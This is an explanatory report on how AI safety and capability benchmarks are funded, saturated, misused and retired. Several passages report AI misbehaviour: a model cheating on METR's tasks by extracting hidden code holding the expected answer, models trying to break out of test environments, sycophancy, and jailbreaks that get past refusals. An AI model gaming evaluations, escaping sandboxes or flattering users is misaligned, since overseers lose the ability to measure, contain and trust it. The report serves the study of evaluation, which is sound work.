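Falling prices are of limited help to people testing for dangerous capabilities, who need to test the newest models. Those models perform better when testers spend more on each task, and Cottier estimates that thorough and timely evaluation could cost millions of dollars a year. By the time a capability is cheap to test, people who want to misuse it can also use it cheaply. Falling prices therefore make old tests cheaper to rerun at the level of performance they were built to measure, but do little for new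 tests that only the most expensive models can attempt.

### Who pays and who gets access

Open Philanthropy expected to give grants of $200,000 to $5 million for projects lasting six months to two years. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, the recent rate METR found, it would grow almost threefold in six months and 64-fold in two years. A team with a two-year grant therefore has to design tasks for models far more capable than any it can test them on.

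An earlier request, from November 2023, funded new benchmarks. By early 2025, government institutes in Britain and the United States had used several of them to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, which is fast for both building and adoption. But Open Philanthropy listed LAB-Bench, a biology test the institutes had used, as an example of a benchmark at or near saturation. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of five categories.

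Testing a model before its release requires the developer's permission as well as money. In July 2026, testers told Axios that developers sometimes gave them only days for testing, when they had once had weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He attributes short testing periods, limited access and even expensive benchmarks to this dependence.

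Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks (METR, 2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR, and could review and edit the published summary. METR says that a full time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, including around 1,000 runs, restarts when the infrastructure fails, and checks of suspicious results by several reviewers. Ten business days is barely enough time for this.

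More access doesn't guarantee a usable measurement. In June, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. METR ran its time-horizon suite, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. More staff could review more runs, but neither money nor access fully solves this problem.

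### Money, experts or access

If a lack of money caused the lag in safety benchmarks, a larger budget should shorten it. A rough check is to estimate the cost of measuring the missing times for METR's long tasks. Suppose the 26 tasks without measured times take an average of 20 hours each, and METR wants three successful attempts at each. That would take 1,560 hours and cost $78,000 at the minimum rate of $50 an hour. If half of all attempts failed and took as long as the successful ones, the total would be $156,000, which is less than the smallest grant Open Philanthropy expected to make.

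The real cost would be higher, since METR would also have to recruit and supervise the experts, and $50 an hour may not persuade many of them to give up several days. But the small sum suggests that wages alone didn't stop METR from measuring the times. A shortage of willing experts is a more plausible reason, and METR has had the same problem elsewhere. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a trial of how much AI speeds up programmers. Some declined to take part, or left out certain work, because they expected AI to make that work faster. Higher pay might have persuaded some of them, so expense and scarcity aren't fully separate explanations.

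A lack of money more clearly holds up tests that need zero-day flaws. These flaws are sold at known prices, so a tester with a few million dollars could buy enough for a benchmark, although many people would object to supporting that market. Money also limits repeat runs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard could measure reliability and keep testing new models if it had several times its budget.

Running costs are a much weaker reason for the developers themselves to keep using old safety tests. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, and even running the leaderboard's whole programme eight times, for $320,000, costs less than 1% of that. A developer that keeps using an old test must have some other reason, such as a shortage of specialist staff or a lack of interest in a harder result.

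Restricted access explains why outsiders test few models before release and can't always remove the filters. It doesn't explain why METR had no published horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5 in August 2026, though all three were public. METR says that its capacity is limited and that it sets priorities. Restricted access also doesn't prevent anyone from building a harder test with public models, but it probably makes the work less attractive, because a team may spend a year on a benchmark and then get only a few days with the model it most wants to test.

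The limiting factor therefore seems to differ by stage. Skilled staff and calendar time limit long tasks and human trials, money limits repeat runs and purchases of rare material, and access matters most in the weeks before a release. These conclusions rest on a handful of cases, many from METR, which publishes more about its methods than most testers. A full account of one safety benchmark's budget, staff hours and delays would make it much easier to separate these causes, but nobody seems to have published one.

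METR's new arrangement with Anthropic may provide some evidence of how much access matters. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. If access has been the main constraint, METR should now be able to test Anthropic's models sooner and more thoroughly than other companies' models. Outsiders may not see the difference, judging by an earlier stay in which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let them share their main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

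## Reviews of the safety benchmarks in use

By the end of 2024, researchers had published at least 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) found that the developers of leading models had reported results on only 14 of them, and that the five most popular dated from 2022 or earlier. Developers passed over newer tests that anyone could download for free, so the high cost of building tests can't explain their choice, though it may explain the shortage of difficult tests for dangerous capabilities.

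### What developers reported in 2024

Röttger and colleagues began with a list of 44 datasets, added 51 that other researchers suggested, and found 49 more by following references. They included only text datasets and defined safety broadly, from social bias to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Only nine of the 144 datasets existed by the end of 2020, while 59 came out in 2024. More than half of those 59 reused at least some older data.

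The team checked which safety datasets developers used for the 50 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena in July 2024, which came from 29 releases. Developers reported no safety results for 13 of these releases, and used private data they didn't disclose for 11 of the other 16. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was the most popular open dataset, with results in eight releases. BBQ, a test of social bias, appeared in six, and no other dataset appeared in more than three. In two of the five most popular tests, the model has to continue a snippet of text, which is not how people use a chatbot.

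The figure of 14 out of 144 overstates the neglect, because many of the datasets came out after the models did. But 85 existed by the end of 2023, and 14 would be only about a sixth of those.

These numbers fit the comparability argument poorly. A developer that dropped TruthfulQA would have lost comparisons with at most seven other releases, so no safety test was as hard for developers to drop as MMLU once was. The private data also limits what anyone can conclude, because a developer may have replaced its internal safety tests every few months while publishing results on the same old public ones.

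### The record in 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but few report results on benchmarks of "responsible AI", which covers safety, fairness and factuality. According to AI News, most cells in the index's table of responsible AI benchmarks are empty. Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model in the table with results on more than two benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 is the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, a standard test of refusals.

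An empty cell means that the developer didn't report that test. It may have run other safety tests, which readers can look for in the system card, since developers usually leave safety results out of their announcements. Ulurmak and Kurban examined model cards, system cards, public safety reports and independent evaluations for ten models and found no broad safety test that developers applied in the same way to all ten. Developers used different attacks, judges and limits on the number of attempts.

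The number of attempts alone can change a result greatly. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Two system cards could therefore give success rates of 5% and 64% for equally vulnerable models if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed 20.

Documents for open-weight models are often vaguer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the safety sections of these models' cards frequently warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test. Whether a card mentions safety depends more on who made the model than on how popular it is.

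*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 release reports from developers with 248 later sources, most of them from outside evaluators, on seven topics such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers' reporting was sparse, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact, while outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. In interviews, developers said they gave such reporting low priority unless it helped sell the product or comply with rules. The interviews support the incentive argument more directly than most of the evidence on capability tests does, because they were with the people who decide what to publish. However, the study left out tests of dangerous capabilities, such as those involving biological weapons, and developers may treat those tests differently.

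### How safety tests differ from capability tests

Unlike a capability test, a safety test requires a judgement about what counts as harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with GPT-2 and GPT-5. GPT-5 is far more capable, but someone could judge it less safe because it might help to design a weapon, which GPT-2 can't do. The judgement also depends on the user, since the same knowledge of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner.

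Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recorded how each one worked.

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed, predefined set of data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only for known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly on pass-or-fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges, without a longer conversation | 143 | 68% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes degrees of harm | 36 | 17% |

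Most capability benchmarks use fixed data too, but it causes an extra problem in safety testing. A fixed set of mathematics problems becomes easier only because models change, whereas a fixed set of jailbreaks also goes out of date when attackers invent new ones. Developers can train their models to refuse the published prompts, which raises the score without making the models much safer against other prompts.

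Pass-or-fail rates leave out how often people make dangerous requests and how much harm an answer could do. Suppose two chatbots get the same benchmark score because each gives a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous requests. If one in 1,000 requests to the first chatbot is dangerous, and one in 100 to the second, a million requests to each will produce 20 harmful answers from the first and 200 from the second.

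Yu and colleagues apply their criteria to AIR 2024, a benchmark based on eight government regulations and 16 company policies. It scores a refusal as 1, an ambiguous reply as 0.5 and harmful help as 0, which is better than a plain pass or fail. It also covers more risks than three earlier benchmarks, the broadest of which included only 71% of AIR 2024's third-level risk categories. But it tests only single exchanges, reports refusal rates without margins of error, and barely covers risks that are not yet in any regulation or policy. Its developers plan to update the risk categories but have no system for continually adding new attacks.

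Some of these demands conflict with the purpose of a benchmark. Only two of the 210 tests were designed to find entirely unforeseen kinds of failure, and a fixed list of questions is poorly suited to finding them. A test that keeps changing can catch new problems, but it makes this year's scores harder to compare with last year's.

### Safety tests that track general ability

A safety score can also rise simply because a model has become more capable. A developer could then train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this "safetywashing", and in *Safetywashing* they tried to find out which tests make it possible.

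They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on 12 benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K. They rescaled the results on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. If B is the table of rescaled results, with a row for each model, and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model i is

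Cᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety test, which compares the order of the models on the two measures. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models came in the same order on both measures except that the top two swapped places, Σd² would be 2 and the correlation would be 0.9, or 90%. Ren and colleagues reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

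| Test | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists the jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Shows little social bias | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
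| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

GPQA is on the list because its makers hoped researchers would use it to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. About half of the safety tests were closely correlated with general capability. One of them was ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the safetywashing study, helped create.

Ren and colleagues point out that capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another. Comparing the safety tests with that figure makes them look more like capability tests than they are, because their correlations are with a score that combines 12 benchmarks and is less noisy than any one of them. A fairer comparison is with the correlation between a typical capability benchmark and the combined score, which should be roughly √0.708, or 84%. The correlations for TruthfulQA and ETHICS come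 close to that, so the main conclusion holds. Both tests ranked these models much as an ordinary capability benchmark would.

BBQ has two sets of questions that a report can easily confuse. The ambiguous questions test for bias, and scores on them had a negative correlation with capability. BBQ's makers included the unambiguous questions as a contrast, and scores on those had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented results on the unambiguous questions as a measure of safety.

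#### Why correlation isn't enough to reject a test

A test that correlates highly with capability can still measure something of value. More capable models may really have fewer misconceptions, which benefits users. Ren and colleagues accept this but argue that such a property will probably improve as models grow, so safety researchers should spend their time on problems that won't go away by themselves.

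WMDP has the strongest correlation with capability in the table, and the sign is negative only because a higher score means the model has less hazardous knowledge. The correlation is no reason to discard the test, since hazardous knowledge is a kind of capability and testers want to know when it increases. Correlation with capability counts against a test only when someone uses the score as evidence of safety work that goes beyond making the model more capable.

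A test can also mislead in comparisons between models but be useful for comparing versions of the same model. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in Ren and colleagues' comparison of chat models. It may still help researchers compare two ways of adjusting a single model's confidence, because the model's underlying knowledge stays much the same.

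The models in the study also ranged from very small ones to the best open models of early 2024. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a wide range makes a strong correlation easier to find, and the correlation could be weaker among today's frontier models. Finally, a low correlation doesn't make a test good, since random scores would also have a correlation of about zero.

### TruthfulQA, an old safety test that stayed in use

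*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced 817 questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods from models. It described these errors as "unlikely to be solved by scaling up models", which was a good reason to treat the test as a measure of safety. Three years later, Ren and colleagues found that scores on its multiple-choice version rose with both capability and training compute. The pattern held even for base models, where the correlation with capability was 69.7%. Larger models may also have had better data or seen the questions in training, so this doesn't prove that scale alone fixed the problem, but the test no longer measured a failure that persisted as models grew.

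TruthfulQA was only moderately saturated on the index described earlier. Its scores could still be used to distinguish models, but the reason for a difference was unclear. The higher-scoring model might know more, have memorized the questions, or happen to agree with answers that are now out of date.

A high TruthfulQA score is also weak evidence of honesty. A model can make statements that match the facts (truthfulness) without saying what it takes to be true (honesty). Among the same chat models, the more capable ones did better on TruthfulQA but were also more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred.

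As early as 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans warned that a high score on TruthfulQA didn't show that a model would be truthful in a specialised field, although a low score did show a lack of robustness. Newer tests make it much easier to compare models on factual reliability. On one that Stanford HAI describes, 26 top models made up answers at rates ranging from 22% to 94%.

Convenience may partly explain why TruthfulQA has stayed in use. Four of the nine popular benchmark collections that Röttger and colleagues examined included it, more than any other open safety dataset, so developers who ran one of those four got a TruthfulQA score with no extra work. Developers often presented it as a capability test, so some may have kept it for reasons unrelated to safety. Academics cited it increasingly often, but no later review seems to have counted how many frontier developers still report it in 2026.

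### Cyber tests that models have outgrown

Tests of hacking ability became outdated much faster. Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* cites the AI Index, which found that the share of cybersecurity problems AI models solve rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were outpacing the older benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly used isolated tasks, such as staged hacking puzzles or flaws that programmers had already fixed.

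David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with some additional training and human expertise. By the end of 2025, the company considered these benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it has an interest in calling public tests inadequate, and its agents weren't off-the-shelf models. Still, the AI Index figure is consistent with Slater's account.

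Slater wants tests that run longer attacks in realistic networks and measure how much effort or money an attack takes. In late June the testing company Irregular released a replacement benchmark of offensive tasks, such as running code on someone else's machine and reaching a restricted network. The security company Wiz and Vals AI have been developing similar benchmarks. One difficulty with realistic tests is that, according to Slater, models increasingly try to break out of the closed environments in which testers run them.

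US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Classified tests should leak less into training data, and officials could cover flaws that would be dangerous to publish. But outsiders couldn't check whether a classified test had become too easy.

### Two errors

A saturated safety test can mislead people in two different ways, depending on whether it measures a dangerous capability or good behaviour.

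Suppose a hacking test has 40 puzzles, and one model solves 39 while its successor solves all 40. The successor might also be able to take over a company's network, but the test has no task hard enough to show it. The scores show a minimum level of skill for both models, but not how much the risk has risen since models reached that level. A reader who sees nearly flat scores may wrongly conclude that the risk has levelled off.

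Suppose a model refuses all 500 harmful requests in a safety test. Even if real harmful requests were exactly like those in the test, the model's true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 6,000 harmful answers. Attackers also choose requests that are unlike those in the test. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark covered by Stanford HAI, several frontier models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. Even a perfect score on the ordinary questions would therefore not have shown that a model was safe against jailbreaks.

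Measured safety also depends on the test format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that it could differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and that results in one format didn't predict the size of the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) adds that some failures, such as an agent's reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) summarises the report's idea of an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and a model's actual usefulness or risk. The gap's causes include narrow tests, contamination, and differences between test conditions and real ones. A harder benchmark would help with the narrowness, but a model could still behave differently once it has other tools and users.

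Old tests of dangerous capabilities and old tests of good behaviour both keep some value. A low score on an easy capability test can still help rule out a dangerous capability, if the model performed as well as it could. A low score on a behaviour test is a warning, so even an old refusal test is worth rerunning on new models.

Developers also have less incentive to replace an old test of good behaviour than a capability benchmark like GPQA Diamond. The developer of the best model can use a harder capability benchmark to show its lead, but a harder test of good behaviour mostly reveals failures, so a company may be content with an old one that its model passes. None of these reviews followed individual developers over time to see whether they behave this way.

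Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, propose that companies test each model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without safeguards would show what the model can do, and testing with them would show how much of that an ordinary user can access. They found that leading companies rarely did both and often described their results too vaguely to inform policy. If a company reports only that its finished model refuses dangerous requests, readers can't tell how much harm the model could do if someone bypassed the refusals.

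## Trials of ways to shorten the lag

Better reporting alone wouldn't keep safety tests, or any others, up to date. Researchers have tried replacing a benchmark's questions, repairing faulty ones, and putting scores from different tests on a common scale. They have also proposed issuing public notices for outdated tests and designing new ones to be harder. Several of these methods improve the measurements, but there is much less evidence that they make developers adopt new tests or drop old ones sooner.

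### Replacing questions regularly

LiveBench, the general test on which the top models were almost tied at about 79%, is one of the best-documented attempts to keep questions fresh. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes 18 tasks, most of which use recent material or harder versions of older tests. In one task, software adds common spelling mistakes to summaries of new scientific papers, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. The original summary is the answer key, so the makers can produce new questions quickly and score the answers without a human or a second model as judge.

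White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so that the whole test would change about every six months. New questions stay private for a month. Older models have to answer the new questions too, so the team limits the work to 50 models and 200 questions a month, or 10,000 answers. The team says its institutions can easily afford this, but someone also has to prepare the new material.

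The updates came more slowly than planned. The documentation for *LiveBench* in Inspect Evals, which provides software for running the test, refers to a release from 24 June 2024. White and colleagues' paper includes a version of GPT-4o from 20 November but describes only two updates. The first added 90 questions, bringing the total to 1,000, and the second replaced 132 of those.

Models kept almost the same order after each update, with a rank correlation above 0.997, while their average score fell by about 1.2% over the two updates. White and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the test is getting harder. More than four-fifths of the questions stayed the same each time, and the models ranged from very weak to very strong, both of which make a stable order more likely. The order might change if all the questions were replaced.

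Harder questions keep the test difficult, but they also make scores from different dates hard to compare. Suppose a model scores 60% in January and would score only 50% on the harder questions in use by July. A new model that scores 60% in July is better, but both published scores are 60%. Epoch AI notes that each LiveBench release has a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, so comparisons within a release are fair. Inspect Evals lets users choose a release by date. It also warns that an update could break its code if a new type of task needs a different scoring method, so the people who run the test have to do some of the upkeep.

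Scores copied to other websites can easily lose their dates. In August 2026, the price-comparison site AnotherWrapper ranked o3-mini first on LiveBench with 84.6%, ahead of the much newer GPT-5.5 with 80.7%. On Vals AI's page for *LiveCodeBench*, a programming test, GPT-5.5 scores 85.3% and o3-mini scores 71.5%. AnotherWrapper may have mixed scores from different LiveBench releases, or compared a score on one category with a score on the whole test.

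#### Dated programming problems

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) protects against contamination without keeping its problems secret. It collects problems from three programming contest sites and records the date of each contest, so evaluators can limit a test to problems published after the model's training data ended.

The dates soon revealed that DeepSeek's model did much worse on problems from the contest site LeetCode published after August 2023, and that GPT-4o did much worse on those published after October 2023, close to the end of its training data. A general rise in the difficulty of contest problems is an unlikely explanation because, according to systems-analysis.ru's wiki article *LiveCodeBench*, the same models' results on AtCoder, another contest site, were much steadier from month to month. LeetCode's problems alone could still have become harder.

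Even with a date filter, scores from different periods aren't comparable if the mix of easy, medium and hard problems changes. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o solved 88.3% of the easy problems, 33.2% of the medium ones and 4.2% of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall score would be 41.9%. If half the problems were easy and the rest were evenly split between medium and hard, it would be 53.5%. LiveCodeBench also provides separate scores for the three levels, which can be compared across periods unless the difficulty within a level changes.

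The filter also leaves fewer problems to test on. LiveCodeBench's sixth release has 1,055 problems, but only 175 of them are new since the fifth. For a model that solves 85%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points on the full set and 2.7 on the new problems alone. Using only the new problems therefore gives the best protection against contamination but a less precise score.

The method depends above all on a steady supply of new problems. According to the article on systems-analysis.ru, the sixth release was still the latest in the official repository on 10 July 2026, and its newest problems dated from April 2025, more than a year earlier. A model trained on later data could have seen every problem in the benchmark.

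By September 2026, Vals AI had archived LiveCodeBench as saturated, with a top score of 90.52%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* page lists a same-sized set as not saturated, so evaluators can disagree about whether to retire the same test. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) introduces a harder test with regularly updated problems from programming olympiads and similar contests, but developers who switch to it can't compare their results directly with scores on the original.

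Regularly replacing a test's questions mainly delays the point at which it stops distinguishing between models. New versions can also be quicker to build, because the format and scoring software already exist, and quicker to adopt, because users already know the test. But if the new questions are only as hard as the old ones, models can nearly saturate the test from the start, as they did with AIME 2026.

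Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular refreshes, partly because their small comparison did not support relying on private test sets. But they didn't compare refreshed benchmarks with fixed ones, so it is still unknown how much longer refreshed tests last. LiveBench is refreshed regularly but still has a high saturation index, which is a reason not to expect too much from refreshes.

### Repairing faulty questions

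Repairing a benchmark keeps most of the existing test, so it should take less work than building a new one. Finding the faults is the slow part, since experts may have to read thousands of questions. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes how Sanmi Koyejo, Sang Truong and their colleagues reduced this work. They used statistical methods from measurement theory to find questions that an unusually large number of models got wrong. A language model then explained what might be wrong with these questions, and people made the final check.

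Across nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the questions the method flagged had real faults, so it saves reviewers time. That figure doesn't measure how many faults the method missed. Wrong answer keys that most models agree with would be especially hard to find this way, because the models' scores would look normal.

Some of the faults were in the scoring rather than in the questions. In one benchmark, the software accepted "$5" but marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong. Such a fault can affect equally good models very unequally, because a model that always writes out the currency loses the mark every time.

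DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom among the models compared on the original version of a benchmark, but second on the revised version. When models have similar scores, correcting a few questions can be enough to cause such a jump. Faults can therefore greatly change a ranking, but this is a single example, probably one of the most dramatic, and doesn't show how often that happens. Stanford HAI also reports that one in twenty benchmarks is invalid, but its method is designed to find faulty questions, so the figure may well refer to questions.

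Koyejo called benchmark makers' reaction "mixed". Most agreed that measurements should be more reliable, but many were reluctant to commit to continuous improvement. This suggests that the cost of finding faults isn't the only obstacle, as does Jiang and colleagues' check of outdated facts, which cost only about six cents a question. Researchers may get much less credit for maintaining a test than for publishing a new one.

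Correcting an existing benchmark can reduce the need for a new one and save the time needed to build it. But models usually score higher on the corrected version, so it may saturate sooner. Developers also have to adopt it. The Stanford study measured how well reviewers could find faults, and developers could still keep using the uncorrected version.

### Linking an old test to a new one

Developers who adopt a new benchmark have few earlier scores to compare with their own. If a few models have scores on both the old benchmark and the new one, researchers can use those results to estimate how models tested only on the old benchmark would score on the new one.

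Suppose model X scored 50% on an old test and model Z scored 50% on a new one. Only model Y took both, scoring 80% on the old test and 20% on the new. On the old test, Y gave four right answers for every wrong one, so its odds of a right answer were 4 to 1. On the new test, its odds were 1 to 4, one-sixteenth as high.

If moving to the new test lowers every model's odds by the same factor of 16, then X, which had even odds on the old test, would have odds of 1 to 16 on the new one, or a score of 1/17. Z had even odds on the new test, so it would have odds of 16 to 1 on the old one, or a score of 16/17.

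| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | About 6% (estimated) |
| Y | 80% | 20% |
| Z | About 94% (estimated) | 50% |

The calculation uses the same formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with one slope for both tests. The estimates put Z far ahead of X, although the two have no test in common. In effect, results on the new test can be compared with results on the old one.

The assumption fails if Y is unusually good at one of the tests. Suppose Y had seen some of the old questions in training and would otherwise have scored 50% on that test. The new test would then lower the odds by a factor of only 4, and the estimates would become 20% for X on the new test and 80% for Z on the old one. With only one shared model, nobody could detect the mistake from the scores. More shared models would help if only a few had seen the questions, but not if every developer had tuned its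 models to the old test. The assumption can also fail because the tests measure different abilities, and a model that improves at programming needn't improve equally at history.

Researchers also have to link the two tests before the old one saturates. If Y got 98 of 100 old questions right, its odds of a right answer would be 49 to 1. One more right answer would make them 99 to 1, which roughly doubles the estimated difference in difficulty between the tests. Running both tests is therefore most useful while the strongest models still make a fair number of mistakes on the old one, but developers often don't yet feel any need for a replacement then.

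Linking is already useful for studying long periods. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after its March 2023 release, while no other model has led for much more than three months.

A common scale should in principle shorten adoption lag, and also retirement lag, because it removes one reason to keep an old test. But OpenAI still reported GPQA Diamond in September 2026, after Epoch AI had published its index. This suggests that missing comparisons weren't the only reason the test stayed in use. The evidence is weak, though, because customers who read an announcement may prefer familiar scores to an estimate on a scale they don't know.

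### Indexes that change their parts

An organisation can also combine several benchmarks into one score and replace each one as it goes out of date. Artificial Analysis publishes such an index, which had reached version 5 when Lambert (2026) discussed it on 28 October in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*.

When the publisher adds a new test to such an index, it can run the test on many models at once, and readers see the result in a headline number they already follow. A removed test stops affecting that number immediately. An index can therefore shorten both adoption lag and retirement lag, at least for the publisher and its readers, though developers may still choose other tests for their own announcements.

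Changing a benchmark's categories breaks the continuity of its overall scores. LiveBench's overall score is the average of its category scores. It began with six categories, while *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, counts 21 datasets in seven categories. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 64.7% over the original six. If it scored 40% on a seventh, its overall score would fall to 61.2%, even though neither the model nor its answers to the other questions had changed. If the publisher also replaced old categories, the fall could be much larger.

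Readers therefore need to know which version of the index each score comes from before they compare a model that scored 61 with one that scored 65. The publisher can run older models on the new parts and recalculate their scores, but only while it still has access to those models. For models that developers have withdrawn, it would have to estimate the missing results by linking, with the same risk that the shared models are unusual. Rerunning older models is also more expensive if the new parts are long tasks for agents.

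Frequent new versions don't solve the problem of finding good tests to put in them. Lambert writes that raising scores is expensive but people know how to do it, while they are much less clear on how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. An index can only add a suitable replacement after someone has built it, so it doesn't shorten the time needed to build one. Artificial Analysis's versions are an example of a publisher changing tests under a familiar name. A study of their effect would need to check whether developers changed their own choice of tests afterwards.

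### Formal deprecation

If old tests stay in use because nobody has the job of retiring them, a recognised body could take on that job. San Joaquin and colleagues propose a procedure and list seven reasons to deprecate a benchmark:

- saturation;
- contamination;
- statistical bias, as when nearly all the correct answers are "normal" and a model can score well without finding a single anomaly;
- a high rate of errors in the answer key;
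- a task that no longer matters;
- assumptions that no longer hold;
- changes in the meaning of words or labels over time.

One example they give of an outdated assumption comes from a test in which a model has to find one fact hidden in a long text. Many real systems have to retrieve several pieces of information and reason about them together, so a perfect score may be weak evidence of how well a model would do in such a system.

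San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds. They want the criteria to develop like case law, through precedent and experience. This leaves room for judgement but postpones the hardest decisions. Most benchmarks change category on the saturation index described earlier when the effective number of questions changes, so an official would have to defend the choice of that number to a developer who objected.

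#### Assessment, reporting and notification

In the assessment, the benchmark's makers or an outside body regularly review its scores, published criticism and user comments, then decide whether to deprecate all or part of the test. A test with some leaked questions might need only those questions removed, while a test of an irrelevant task should usually be deprecated entirely. If an outside body makes the decision, the makers should be able to appeal, and independent experts should review the case.

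The body then publishes a report that identifies the affected version and gives the evidence, a timetable and any alternative tests. The report also explains how to interpret old results and allows continued use for purposes such as research on benchmarks. Finally, the body notifies users through the channels where the benchmark first appeared and contacts the most important users directly. Catalogues would mark the benchmark clearly, much as journals mark retracted papers.

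San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to enforce the AI Act, could keep a list of deprecated tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The Office would examine the scores in developers' documents, run tests or consult experts, and notify national authorities of its decisions. Developers with models on the European market would then have to update their documents by a deadline. San Joaquin and colleagues also recommend restricting access to models that developers have evaluated on deprecated tests, to discourage the use of those tests.

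That last measure could do harm if officials applied it strictly, because a developer may have good reason to run an old test alongside a new one, for example to check for faults or to link the two. A rule against using a deprecated test as the only evidence of safety would address the main danger without discouraging these uses.

A body that names a replacement benchmark would also have to keep checking it, or its notice could send people to another faulty test. The paper includes two fictional sample notices that describe real faults in SWE-bench and its smaller version. One, dated May 2025, announces that parts of SWE-bench will be deprecated from November and recommends SWE-bench Verified. About three months after that November date, OpenAI told developers to stop using Verified, and it later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro too.

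The procedure is mainly meant to shorten retirement lag, though it might also shorten adoption lag when a notice names a good alternative. San Joaquin and colleagues expect benchmarks to be cheaper to deprecate than training data, because developers can run a new test on existing models without retraining them. But reviews and appeals still cost money, and rerunning agent tests can be expensive. The paper is a proposal with invented scenarios, so it has no data on how developers respond to such a list.

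Vals AI archived LiveCodeBench and gave saturation as the reason, a modest real example of a retirement notice. It keeps the old results available but no longer tests new models on the benchmark. The decision applies only to Vals AI's own programme, so developers can still report LiveCodeBench scores.

### Making new tests harder to outgrow

Benchmark makers could instead try to design tests that last longer. In May 2026, Epoch AI proposed dropping at least one of four features of the usual reasoning test: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and tasks that human experts do better than AI. Each choice has different drawbacks.

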